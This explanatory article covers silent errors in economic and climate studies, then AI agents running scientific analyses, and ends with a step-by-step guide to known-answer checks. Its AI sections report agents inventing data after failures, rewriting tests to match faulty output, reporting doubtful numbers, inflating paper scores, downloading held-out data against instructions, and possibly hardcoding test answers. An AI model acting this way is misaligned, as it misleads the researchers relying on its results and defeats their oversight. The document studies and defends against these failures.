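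A test using the numbers 1 to 20 can still miss an error. If a formula left out both the first row and the last, the average would be (210 − 1 − 20) / 18 = 10.5, the same as the correct average. Counting the entries would catch this error, because a missing row lowers the count whatever its value is. In the real spreadsheet, a count over the same rows as the average would have returned 7 countries, when there should have been 8 even after leaving out the years that Reinhart and Rogoff chose to exclude. The expected number has to come from the separate sheets for each country, since a count copied from the summary would repeat the mistake.

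The analyst enters the test numbers in the summary column, so they cannot reveal earlier errors, such as the copying error in New Zealand's figure. To find that error, the analyst could change the growth figure on New Zealand's own sheet and see whether the summary changes too. A summary figure typed by hand will stay the same.

Typing over the column can also hide a fault. While preparing the errata, Reinhart and Rogoff checked every cell and found a few that looked blank but were not. These had shifted some results by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Filling the column with 1 to 20 would have overwritten any such cells. Counting the values in the original column might have found them, if the spreadsheet treated them as numbers.

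None of these checks tests the disputed choices. A spreadsheet with a correct formula and no copying errors would pass them all and return 0.3%, while Herndon and colleagues' method returns 2.2%. That 1.9-point difference is much larger than the effect of the formula error. Economists have to settle it by arguing about the data and the weights, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

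### A result that depended on New Zealand

Analysts can still check how much a result depends on any one country by leaving out each country in turn. Without New Zealand, the published average of −0.1% becomes 7.4 / 6 = 1.2%. Leaving out any one of the other six gives an average between −0.6% and 0.3%. This check takes a few minutes and would have shown that the paper's most striking number came largely from one country in one year.

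This test shows where to look for errors but does not prove that there are any, since a country with correct data can still have a large effect. For New Zealand, Rogoff later acknowledged a probable transcription error in the widely used historical dataset that had supplied the growth figures. That dataset shows a fall of 7.6% in 1951, while New Zealand's own historical statistics show a boom of about 14% to 16% that year and put the slump in 1952. Reinhart and Rogoff could not tell for certain which dates were right.

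In the errata, the choice of dataset doubles average growth at debt above 90% of GDP, from 1.0% with the original dataset to 2.0% with the other. Both figures use the repaired formula and include the restored data for 1948 and 1949. Neither shows whether debt slows growth, because a recession can itself raise a country's debt.

### An estimate of climate damage three times larger than others

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They used records from regions around the world to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, and then projected those effects forward. They calculated that by the middle of the century incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change.

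With high emissions, the same model gave a loss of 62% by 2100. Critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025) put this at roughly three times similar earlier estimates. One of the journal's reviewers had also found the results too large to believe easily, but later approved the paper, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The NGFS, a network of central banks and financial supervisors, soon built the estimate into the scenarios it publishes for judging climate risks.

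The first correction, in June 2024, did not affect the results. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024) explained in *Author Correction* that every second row of some tables showed decimals instead of percentage points.

In August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reported a much more serious problem. They had rerun the analysis, removing one country at a time. Removing any country other than Uzbekistan barely changed the projections. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% by 2050 and from 62% to 23% by 2100.

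### Why Uzbekistan's economy seemed to collapse

The dataset showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. The Daily Herald reports that the World Bank's figures for the country range from a fall of 0.2% to growth of 7.7%.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the problem to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995–99 came from United Nations reports, and those from 2000 onwards from Uzbekistan's statistics agency. Somebody had converted the earlier figures into local currency at the market exchange rate, but should have used the purchasing-power rate, which compares what money buys in each country. Many things are cheap in poorer countries, so the two rates can differ widely.

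This example uses invented numbers to show how such a mistake creates a false collapse. The UN reports give an income of 2,000 purchasing-power dollars. The purchasing-power rate is 20 som (the local currency) to the dollar, and the market rate is 100 som.

- Correct: 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 som, which is 40,000 / 100 = 400 US dollars at the market rate.
- Mistaken: 2,000 × 100 = 200,000 som, which is 200,000 / 100 = 2,000 US dollars.

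The next year's figure comes from the statistics agency and is already in som. If income is still 40,000 som, the dataset shows a fall from 2,000 to 400 dollars, or 80%, although the economy has not changed. The real mistake explains the break in 2000, when the source changed, but not the jump in 2010.

Such enormous swings strongly influence the fit of a model relating growth to weather. If the false collapse coincides with unusual weather, the weather appears to cause severe damage.

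### Comparing the data with an outside series

Comparing Uzbekistan's growth with the World Bank's national figures should have exposed the fault. They differed by around 90 percentage points in a single year, so even a check with a very generous tolerance would have caught it. The two series also have largely separate sources, and the World Bank's growth figures do not depend on the faulty conversion.

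Yet the people who built the dataset, DOSE, already had a check like this. Wenz, Carr and colleagues (2023) report in *DOSE* that they inspected the figures by hand, looked closely at any jumps, and compared any apparent country-wide slowdown with national records from sources such as the World Bank. These checks confirmed that a steep fall in Egypt was real and caught extra zeros that software had added when reading tables from PDF files. It is unclear why they missed the problem in Uzbekistan's data, but DOSE has more than 46,000 observations, and people who inspect that many by hand will probably overlook some errors.

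The team also calculated how much each region's output varied over time, relative to its average. That measure ignores the order of the years, so a sudden break can look much like steady growth. Some of the highest values were in China, where output really had grown enormously.

A program could instead compare every country's yearly growth with the outside series and list any large differences. The two series must be in comparable units, because a fall in a currency's value can make GDP drop sharply in dollars even if the economy is growing. The program should also run on the final dataset, after all currency conversions. To test the check, the analyst could add a deliberate error, for example by multiplying five years of one country's figures by ten, and see whether that country appears on the list.

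DOSE also offered an even simpler safeguard, a column that marks the years when a country's data source changes. A growth rate calculated across such a change compares figures from two different sources, so it may not reflect real growth. Leaving out those growth rates would have removed the false collapse in 2000, even if nobody had noticed the conversion error.

### Leaving out one country at a time

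The evidence for the other check is direct, because Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang ran it on the faulty analysis and it led them to Uzbekistan's data. It requires no outside data or prior idea of what might be wrong. The check takes 83 extra runs, one for each country in DOSE, and a computer can do them without supervision.

The analyst has to leave out all the data that share the fault. The Potsdam model used regions within countries, and the conversion error affected Uzbekistan's figures as a group, so all of Uzbekistan's regions would have to be dropped together. If only one were dropped, the others would still have pulled the result in the same direction. For the same reason, dropping one country at a time can miss a fault that several countries share, such as a wrong exchange-rate table for half of Asia. Comparing each country's figures with an outside series would still catch such a fault.

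The check can also raise a false alarm. If a country really had suffered a disaster linked to extreme weather, removing it would change the estimate too, and the analyst would be wrong to discard its data. For both New Zealand and Uzbekistan, somebody then had to compare the figures with another source.

### The authors' revision and the retraction

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz accepted that the data were wrong but maintained that their conclusions held. They released a revised analysis in August 2025, with corrected data for Uzbekistan. They also removed growth rates that crossed a change of data source, added a term to allow for curved economic trends, and changed how they calculated the uncertainty. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and the institute's later answers give the results:

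| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of income by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly damage in mid-century | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C | about 6 times | about 5 times |

According to PIK, the revised estimate is also less sensitive to Uzbekistan, and stays within the main range when that country is removed.

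In the Daily Herald's report, Hsiang objects that scientists should not redesign a study to reach the result they prefer. His objection has some force, because the authors changed their method while correcting an error. They had to correct the exchange rate. The extra trend term may well be an improvement, and making a model less vulnerable to bad data is reasonable, but they chose it after learning that the original model depended on one country.

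PIK's summary gives one figure for the corrected data and the new controls together. A breakdown like the one for the debt paper would be more informative. It would apply the original method to the corrected data, then add one change at a time. If the loss stayed near 17% at every step, the defence would be strong. If it fell to around 6% and rose again only with the new trend term, the conclusion would depend on including that term.

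*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too substantial for a correction. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors take full responsibility and say they will submit a new version for peer review. *Nature* retracted another study, on the atmosphere's role in droughts, in September 2026 because of calculation errors, as Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026) reports.

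### A fault that neither check would find

A second criticism, unrelated to Uzbekistan, came from Schötz (2025), who argued in *Matters Arising* that the study underestimated its uncertainty because neighbouring regions' economies tend to rise and fall together. If ten regions always move together, they provide about as much information as one region, so a calculation that treats them as independent makes the margin of error too small by a factor of √10, or about three.

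The authors' revision allowed for such links between regions up to 500 km apart, which is one reason the likely range widened. Schötz told Retraction Watch that this did not solve the problem, because distant regions can belong to the same economic zone. The authors replied that the links weaken with distance. In Schötz's view, a proper correction leaves the results statistically insignificant.

A negative control like the resting brain scans would be more useful in this dispute than comparing the data with World Bank figures or leaving out one country. The analyst could keep the real economic data but shuffle the years of the weather records, so that growth in 1998 is paired with the weather of, say, 2011. Any true effect of weather on growth should then disappear. The World Bank comparison could not settle the dispute, since every number in the dataset might be correct. Leaving out one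 country would not help either, because the remaining regions would still be linked.

The shuffle has to move each year's weather as a single block covering all regions. Shuffling each region separately would remove the similarity between neighbouring regions' weather, and the test would not detect the fault. Weather effects that last for several years would need longer blocks. After a thousand shuffles, about 5% of the analyses should show a significant effect at the usual threshold. A much higher share would mean that the stated uncertainty is too small.

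## How analyses run by AI systems go wrong without warning

People made all the mistakes described so far. Researchers now also hand whole analyses to *AI agents*, language models that plan, write and run code over many steps. An agent may choose the data files, write the formulas and draft the report, so it can make a silent error at almost any stage after the measurement.

Several studies in 2026 measured how often analyses run by AI systems go wrong without warning. Models improve so quickly that an error rate is of little use unless the model is named.

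### Silent errors in 1,054 data-analysis tasks

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers. KramaBench has 104 tasks in which an agent must find and combine files on subjects such as astronomy and wildfires. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. In the main comparison, every agent used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

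The team then examined the runs that scored zero and counted a run as a silent error if the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. DS-STAR, an existing agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, scored zero in 580 runs, and 405 of these (69.8%) were silent errors. Silent errors were almost five times as common as missing answers, which occurred in 84 tasks.

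The team's own system, RADAR, rejects some steps that conflict with what it has already recorded about the data. It made 289 silent errors and left 24 tasks unanswered. The table gives silent errors as a share of the tasks each agent answered.

| Type of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection, such as the wrong files or rows | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a faulty merge | 12.4% | 3.7% |
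| Wrong calculation, wrong output, or fabricated or unsupported data | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

In one task, the agent had to show two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the lists without specifying which rows to match, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other. The resulting table looked tidy but had 25 rows instead of 5. In another task, the agent used a merge that keeps only the entries found in both tables, and one year of data was dropped without warning, just as five countries were left out of the Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet's calculations.

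The counts probably miss some silent errors, because an answer that earned partial credit could contain one. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a cheap model, far behind the best. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models the same engineering problems, with one attempt at the code and no chance to run it. A version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest success rate, 32.9%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest, 87.1%.

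### Valid code with the wrong physics

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent for astrophysics, on 18 tasks and compared it with GPT-4o-mini alone, the small 2024 model that the agent ran on. Both are several generations behind the models of late 2026, so the study is a better guide to what such errors look like than to how often they happen now.

Fourteen of the tasks used CAMB, a standard program for calculating the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Rawat and Flek ran each task ten times in three set-ups and scored the output from 0 to 1. The language model alone scored about 0, mostly because its code failed. CMBAgent scored 0.15 without CAMB's documentation and 0.85 with it.

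Without the documentation, about 47% of CMBAgent's attempts ran with broadly correct settings but calculated the wrong numbers. Even with it, the agent nearly always failed two tasks. In one, most attempts left out a setting that controls the scale of the output, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent calculated the right curve and then replaced it with a single average.

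The other four tasks resembled real research. In one, the agent had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 and how tightly it is packed towards the centre. The published mass is about 930 billion Suns. Over five attempts, the agent's mass estimates ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion Suns, and in three attempts its estimate of the packing was physically unrealistic or stuck at the limit of the search range. The agent reported all of these estimates without a caveat.

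Another task was to estimate the expansion rate of the universe and its share of dark energy from the brightness of exploding stars. These data alone cannot determine the expansion rate, because a dim explosion nearby looks like a bright one farther away. The agent got the share of dark energy right, but for the expansion rate it returned little more than the range it had searched, 50 to 90 km/s/Mpc, and presented this as a measurement. The middle of that range is 70, close to the accepted value, so many readers would not have noticed the error.

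Rawat and Flek say the agent added the expansion rate without authorisation, but the user requested it in the prompt they printed. The agent's real failure was not warning the user that the question could not be answered from the data.

A stronger model made similar mistakes in a wider range of physics. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numbers in 30 published papers by writing the code from scratch. Experts had already reproduced each paper, so the correct results were known. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for numerical accuracy. No agent scored above 90% on every measure in any task. OpenAI has released several newer models since that test in March 2026.

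The agents often described the right equations but coded them wrongly. In one task, an agent reversed a threshold condition, so the simulation left out the main ways electrons escape from an atom. In another, an agent skipped a reordering step before a Fourier transform, which converts between frequencies and times. This moved a pulse of light out of the time window under study, and the output there was almost zero.

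### Invented data

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory used agents to add test cases to a program that simulates tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in fusion reactors. One case needed measurements from a figure in a published paper, so the team asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to read the values off the curves. The agent captured some complicated trends but ignored some data points and made up others. Its output gave no indication of uncertainty, and the team ended up reading the figure by hand.

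The team was going to use these measurements as the known answer for judging its simulation. If nobody had noticed the invented points, they could have made the simulation look more or less accurate than it was.

Agents often invent data after something else has failed. In several tasks, Qiu and colleagues saw the agent write a plausible simulation, run into an error or a slow calculation, and then produce the output files from a simple formula. In one case, it drew the figures from decay curves whose constants it had typed into the code, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

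*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete honestly. In one task, the data file contained nine column headings and no data. In all three tasks of this kind, every model generated artificial data and delivered a substantial report.

Calculations based on invented numbers can look precise. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running the model MiniMax-M3, that had to combine the results of earlier trials. A tool reported that it could not read one source's tables because they were images. The agent filled in the missing averages from scraps of text and assumptions, then calculated effect sizes with confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. It labeled the step a "reconstruction", but the main conclusion still depended on made-up data.

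Nobody has a reliable overall rate for this behaviour. The AutoResearch study found it to be rare, whereas *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure also includes invalid experiments, so the two findings are not comparable. In the 1,054 data-analysis tasks, DS-STAR more often selected the wrong data than made data up. *Beyond fabrication* also warns that most such counts come from expert review or a single AI judge, and that, to its authors' knowledge, no study has tested these verdicts claim by claim against blinded human judgements.

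### How agents check their own code

Agents usually test their code before they finish, but wrong results still get through. Hamdi and colleagues studied why, using 17 tasks in finite-element analysis, which predicts how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. Those two models are fairly recent but not the newest from their makers.

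Each model tried each task five times in two agent set-ups, making 1,020 runs. Ninety-four ended without a submission. Of the 926 submissions, 249 (27%) failed the researchers' independent tests. The table shows what was wrong with the agents' own checks in those 249 cases. One submission can appear in several rows.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the code failed on distorted shapes |
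| Only general properties tested | 175 (70.3%) | The agent checked that a table of stiffness values was symmetrical, which a wrong table can also be |
| Reference calculation shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the code | 71 (28.5%) | The agent misread a material property in the same way in both |
| Test changed, or its result explained away | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output |
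| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | An untested revision gave a negative total for a strain that can only accumulate |
| Test too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero passed |

The 71 cases were not independent checks. Suppose a specification gives a pipe's diameter as 10 cm and an agent reads this as the radius. Its code calculates a cross-section of 3.14 × 10² = 314 cm², when the correct answer is 3.14 × 5² = 78.5 cm². If the agent works out the expected answer from the same misreading, it also gets 314 cm² and the test passes. More tests based on the same misreading would not reveal the error.

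The first two weaknesses make a check less sensitive to errors. A solver that works on a cube may contain an error that affects only distorted shapes, just as the faulty NMR script worked on computers that sorted their files.

The percentages describe only failed submissions, so they do not show how often self-checks miss errors in general. They are also approximate, because the three AI judges that classified the 249 cases agreed completely on only 104, and a fourth model decided the rest.

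### How many errors survive an agent's checks

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly. They had ten models each attempt 89 general computing tasks three times by typing commands. For each run, they recreated the agent's first complete solution and tested it with the official grader, so they could compare the true result with that of the agent's own check.

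Agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. On average, the checks detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When a check found no problem, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

The share of passed solutions that are correct depends on how often an agent is right to begin with. Of every 100 first solutions from GPT-5.5, about 49 were correct and 51 were wrong. Its checks passed about 45 of the correct ones and 26 of the wrong ones, so 45 of the 71 solutions that passed, or 63%, were correct. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, detected a larger share of its errors (70% against 50%), but only 30% of the solutions it passed were correct because so few of its first solutions were. Its detection rate was probably higher because weaker models make more obvious mistakes.

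Checking still raised average accuracy, from 32% for first solutions to 57% for final answers, and all ten models improved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both older than the models in the finite-element study, repaired more than 70% of the errors they detected. These were not scientific tasks, and some of the errors were obvious, such as code that would not compile. Errors may be harder to detect when a wrong program runs normally.

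Agents do not always act on problems they notice. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools returned well-formed but wrong numbers. After a warning that a number had failed a consistency check, agents still reported it in 64.4% of runs, and many mentioned the warning. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Much of the problem was therefore that agents tended to supply a number even when they had reason to doubt it.

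### Errors in working systems and finished papers

Some errors have also come to light in real use, outside the artificial setting of benchmarks. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe 28 incidents from four AI systems that their group built for climate and environmental research. They chose the incidents to illustrate different failures, so the list can't be used to estimate how common each failure is.

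One publicly released system answered questions about local climate. It looked up temperatures on a grid that numbers longitudes from 0 to 360, but it used negative numbers for places west of Greenwich. New York's longitude is about −74, which is 286 on the grid. The grid number nearest to −74 was 0, so the system returned temperatures from the same latitude near the Greenwich meridian, in eastern Spain. The fault affected the whole Western Hemisphere for about 14 months. A test on Paris would have passed, because its longitude is the same in both numbering schemes.

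For more than two years, the same system swapped latitude and longitude when it looked up local wildlife. Both faults were in the software that supplied data to the language model. But when a question about an inland garden returned a deep-sea fish, the model generated an explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems" and did not flag the data as suspect. Reviewers had repeatedly read such answers without noticing the problem.

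Auditors have also found errors in papers written by AI systems. *ScientistOne* (2026) examined 15 papers from each of five such systems and tried to reproduce the main scores. For AI Scientist v2, a system from Sakana AI, the scores matched in only 5 of the 12 papers they could test. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had received scores from several stages of the work and picked the most favourable one, which did not come from the final program. An earlier evaluation of the AI Scientist, summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts.

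### Which errors people and agents share

Most of the agents' errors have a close human equivalent.

| Type of error | Made by people | In AI-run analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign or condition | MsbA structures, satellite temperatures | Reversed threshold in the electron simulation |
| Values attached to the wrong label or place | Duke gene lists, COPD trial | Mismatched rankings, swapped coordinates |
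| Skipped step | Missing conversion in the Mota genome study | Missing reordering before a Fourier transform |
| Data lost without warning | Five countries in the debt spreadsheet | A year lost in a merge |
| Wrong scale | Currency conversion for Uzbekistan | Radiation results wrong by a factor of 100,000 |
| Misfit explained away | Disorder blamed for the poor fit of the MsbA model | Changed tests, the deep-sea fish |
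| Invented data | Normally fraud | Made-up points in a figure, reports on an empty file |

Label errors can also begin in a tool that an agent uses. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a tool that returns a plausible amount for the wrong store while the source table still has the correct amount. The agent could find the error by looking up one entry, as Baggerly and Coombes did with the Duke gene list.

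Analyses run by AI agents differ from those run by people mainly in how data comes to be invented. A person who makes up measurements normally knows it, risks a career and has a reason to hide it. An agent may do it just because a download failed, and may even say so in a code comment. Reviewers who associate fabrication with dishonest colleagues may not think to look for it in routine work. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents filling variables with random numbers and giving them names that suggested climate-model output.

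Agents can also copy human mistakes. In another test case at Idaho, a paper describing a model of tritium release had omitted a term from an equation, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out the same term when it implemented the model. As a result, the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing exposed the omission, but automated checks alone did not.

### Speed, volume and fluent reports

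Bhave and colleagues estimate that an agent helped a developer finish a test case in about six hours, where similar work had taken an experienced contributor four to five days. By this informal comparison, the work went five to seven times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. If a laboratory completes five times as many analyses with the same error rate, it also produces five times as many wrong results, and its reviewers have five times as much to read.

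Errors can also repeat, as when Chang's faulty program affected five papers over several years. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses with no colleague checking its work. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that reviewers can question a human author, who has a reputation to lose, but an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached the result.

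A well-written report makes errors harder to see. People often show uncertainty through rough notes or an unfinished graph, but an agent can write equally polished text about a correct result and an invented one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit of AI-run studies. The audit used a balanced set of cases, so guessing would be right about half the time. Judgements based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate, compared with 81.5% when the workflow files were also available.

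AI-run work also has an advantage, because an agent's code, commands and intermediate results are easy to save automatically. Baggerly and Coombes had to reconstruct the Duke analysis from published fragments. If somebody keeps a complete session log, an auditor can read it to see where a number came from.

### How quickly the results are improving

Better models have raised agents' scores considerably in a short time. Yan and colleagues ran several agents on KramaBench with three language models, GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025 and two from 2026. The table gives average scores on the version in which agents had to find the right files themselves.

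| Agent | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 36% | 48% | 53% |
| DA-Agent | 34% | 47% | 61% |
| RADAR | 46% | 72% | 74% |

Human experts scored 77% on the same benchmark, only three points more than the best combination. The combination scored higher than the experts in astronomy, environment and wildfires, three of the six subjects. GPT-5.6 Luna is not a top model. In the finite-element study, it solved 54.1% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved 82.4%.

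The leading models in that study are close to the best available in December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied for second behind Claude Fable 5.1, and all three wrote correct code in more than four out of five attempts without running it. A success rate of 87.1% still leaves about one wrong program in eight. The errors were concentrated in certain tasks. Across all 15 models, only 4 of 75 attempts at the hardest task succeeded, while 14 of the models solved one of the easier tasks every time.

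A model that writes code well does not necessarily test it well. Hamdi and colleagues also asked the models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 82.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.9%. When one of these two models wrote the code and the other tested it, the better pairing submitted a wrong program in only 6 of 85 runs.

Letting a model run and revise its own code had mixed effects. In the simpler of the two agent set-ups, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash doubled from 32.9% to 65.9%. In the other, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct solutions out of five to none on a task about vibrations in three dimensions.

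Good documentation and tested tools can matter as much as the model, as CMBAgent's results with and without the CAMB manual show. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent analysed river basins without correcting for how much of each grid cell was land. Its results were within a few per cent of the right values and looked fine on a graph. When the same models had to use a set of validated tools, the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%, though there were only seven tasks.

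Systems that write whole papers have improved too. In the *ScientistOne* audit, the new system's reported scores matched in all 12 papers tested, and its method descriptions matched the code in 14 of 15 papers, compared with 5 of 15 for AI Scientist v2. The new system's developers ran the audit, but human reviewers confirmed the problems it flagged.

AI systems are also finding silent errors made by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* family journals. In one paper on brain networks, researchers reported testing their model with 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-5.2 read the code and found only 68 splits, one for each brain region, none of them random.

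## Setting known-answer checks for an AI-run analysis, step by step

AI agents usually test their own code, but many wrong results pass those tests. The person who will rely on the result should therefore set a known-answer check that the agent does not control.

This ten-step procedure uses a small medical trial as its example. An agent has to find how much higher patients score in group A than in group B. One file lists each patient's group, and another lists each patient's score.

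### Steps 1 and 2: list the stages and put the known input in early

The first step is to list everything the analysis does to the data. In the example, the code reads the two files, removes missing scores (recorded as 99), matches each score to a group, averages each group, and subtracts B's average from A's. This list should come from the code and the command log, because an agent's summary may describe a step that the code skips.

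The known input should go in at the first stage on the list, so that the check covers all the later ones. Here that means making two small files of invented patients in the same format as the real files. Typing the invented scores into the finished table of groups and scores would be quicker, but it would leave the reading and matching untested, and labels tend to get separated from their data in those stages. Even with the invented files, the check would not catch a fault in the instrument, like OPERA's badly connected fibre.

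### Step 3: choose values that are all different

Suppose the invented patients in group A score 11, 12 and 16, and those in group B score 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 13 and 3, so the difference should be +10. The table shows how several faults would affect this result, and how they would affect it if every patient in A scored 13 and every patient in B scored 3.

| Fault | A's average − B's average | Result | Result with all 13s and all 3s |
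|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 − 3 | +10 | +10 |
| Group labels swapped | 3 − 13 | −10 | −10 |
| Last patient in each group lost | 11.5 − 2.5 | +9 | +10 |
| Scores moved up one row | 10 − 6 | +4 | +3.3 |
| Middle patient in group B lost | 13 − 3 | +10 | +10 |
| 5 added to every score | 18 − 8 | +10 | +10 |

When the scores move up one row, the first one wraps round to the end. Group A then gets 12, 16 and 2, and group B gets 3, 4 and 11.

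If all the patients in a group have the same score, the check can't detect the loss of the last patient in each group, just as identical numbers would have hidden the missing rows in the debt spreadsheet. With different scores, the check would catch that fault but would still miss the last two faults in the table. Losing the patient who scored 3 leaves scores of 2 and 4, which also average 3, and adding 5 to every score doesn't change the difference between the two averages. The check should therefore also confirm that each group has 3 patients and that the averages are 13 and 3.

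The files also need an example of anything the code is supposed to remove or repair. A seventh patient, in group A with a score of 99, would test whether the code removes missing scores. The result should still be 10, but if the 99 stays in, A's average rises to 34.5 and the result to 31.5.

### Steps 4 and 5: have someone else derive the answer, and hide it

A person should work out the expected answer from the trial's protocol, by hand or with a separate program. For a complicated analysis, choosing the answer first and building data that must produce it is often easier. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, recommends problems of this kind because an agent with internet access may look up the solution to an already solved problem. Another option is to change the conditions of a familiar problem so that the published answer no longer applies.

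The expected answer should not appear in the agent's instructions, folders or code comments. Telling the agent not to look is not enough. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system that had to predict how mutations affect proteins. The team kept some data back for the final test and told the system not to fetch them, but in one run it downloaded them anyway. A rival system, Kosmos, retrieved answers and scores for the same task from the internet, so the team left it out of the comparison. They then blocked the relevant web addresses for their own system and restricted its access to files.

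### Step 6: fix the tolerance

Averaging six small numbers involves no randomness, so the result should be 10 apart from tiny rounding errors, and a tolerance of 0.001 is generous. With a tolerance of 1.5, the check would accept 9, the result when the analysis drops the last patient in each group.

If the code uses random numbers, the tolerance has to allow for variation between runs. When that variation could hide an important fault, the analyst can make the known effect larger or add more invented patients. The analyst should set the tolerance before seeing the agent's result, since they may be tempted to widen it after a near miss.

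### Step 7: run the code used on the real data

An agent asked to test an analysis may write a new, shorter version and test that instead. To prevent this, the agent can save the whole analysis as a script and run it with the same command on both the invented and the real files. A standard program can calculate the script's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits even one character. Recording the hash beside each result shows that both came from the same code.

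Known-answer checks are harder to set if the agent makes decisions as it goes, such as which patients to exclude. Suppose it makes a particular mistake in one run out of five. A check on one run then has an 80% chance of passing, and the agent may still make the mistake in the next run, on the real data. A saved script avoids this problem because it does the same thing every time.

### Step 8: plant a fault

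A check may pass only because it cannot fail. The tester can find out by planting a fault in a copy of the script and running the check again, which software testers call mutation testing. In the example, the tester could swap the group labels in one copy, drop the last row of each group in another and shift the scores in a third. The check should fail on all three copies.

The best errors to plant are ones that agents really make, such as bad merges, lost rows and reversed signs. Another AI system can suggest them, but Abram warns that somebody must confirm that each one is an error and not an acceptable alternative. If the check doesn't catch a planted error, the invented data need changing, as with the lost patient who scored 3.

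Catching every planted fault is encouraging, but the check may still miss others. A check that misses a quarter of such faults would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

### Steps 9 and 10: repeat the check, and decide what a failure stops

The check needs repeating after every change to the code, the data format or the computer, since even a new version of macOS changed the chemistry script's results. The AI model itself may also change. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, notes that several model names have no date and that providers update the model behind them. An agent that rewrites its script next month may use a different model under the same name.

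Before the first run, the person in charge should also write down what happens if the check fails. A suitable rule is that nobody may use any result produced since the last successful check. The script can enforce this by not writing the final table when the check fails. Leaving the decision to the agent is risky, because agents often report a number even after a warning that it is wrong.

With saved intermediate versions, a failure means redoing less work. When Queen and colleagues discovered the forbidden download, they returned to the version saved before it and repeated only the later work.

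Sometimes a check fails because the expected answer is wrong and the code is right. Somebody should find the cause before changing either, and record the reason for the change. Otherwise it is too easy to change the expected answer to match faulty code.

### How a faulty analysis can pass

An agent can pass a check by treating the test data differently from the real data. It might write code that returns 10 for any file called "test", or add 1 to its answer after learning that the answer was 1 too low. The invented files should have ordinary names, and the numbers should change from time to time. With scores of 21, 25 and 29 in group A and 4, 6 and 11 in group B, the answer is 25 − 7 = 18, so code that always returns 10 would fail. After a failure, the agent should get a description of the fault, if somebody has found it, but not the expected number.

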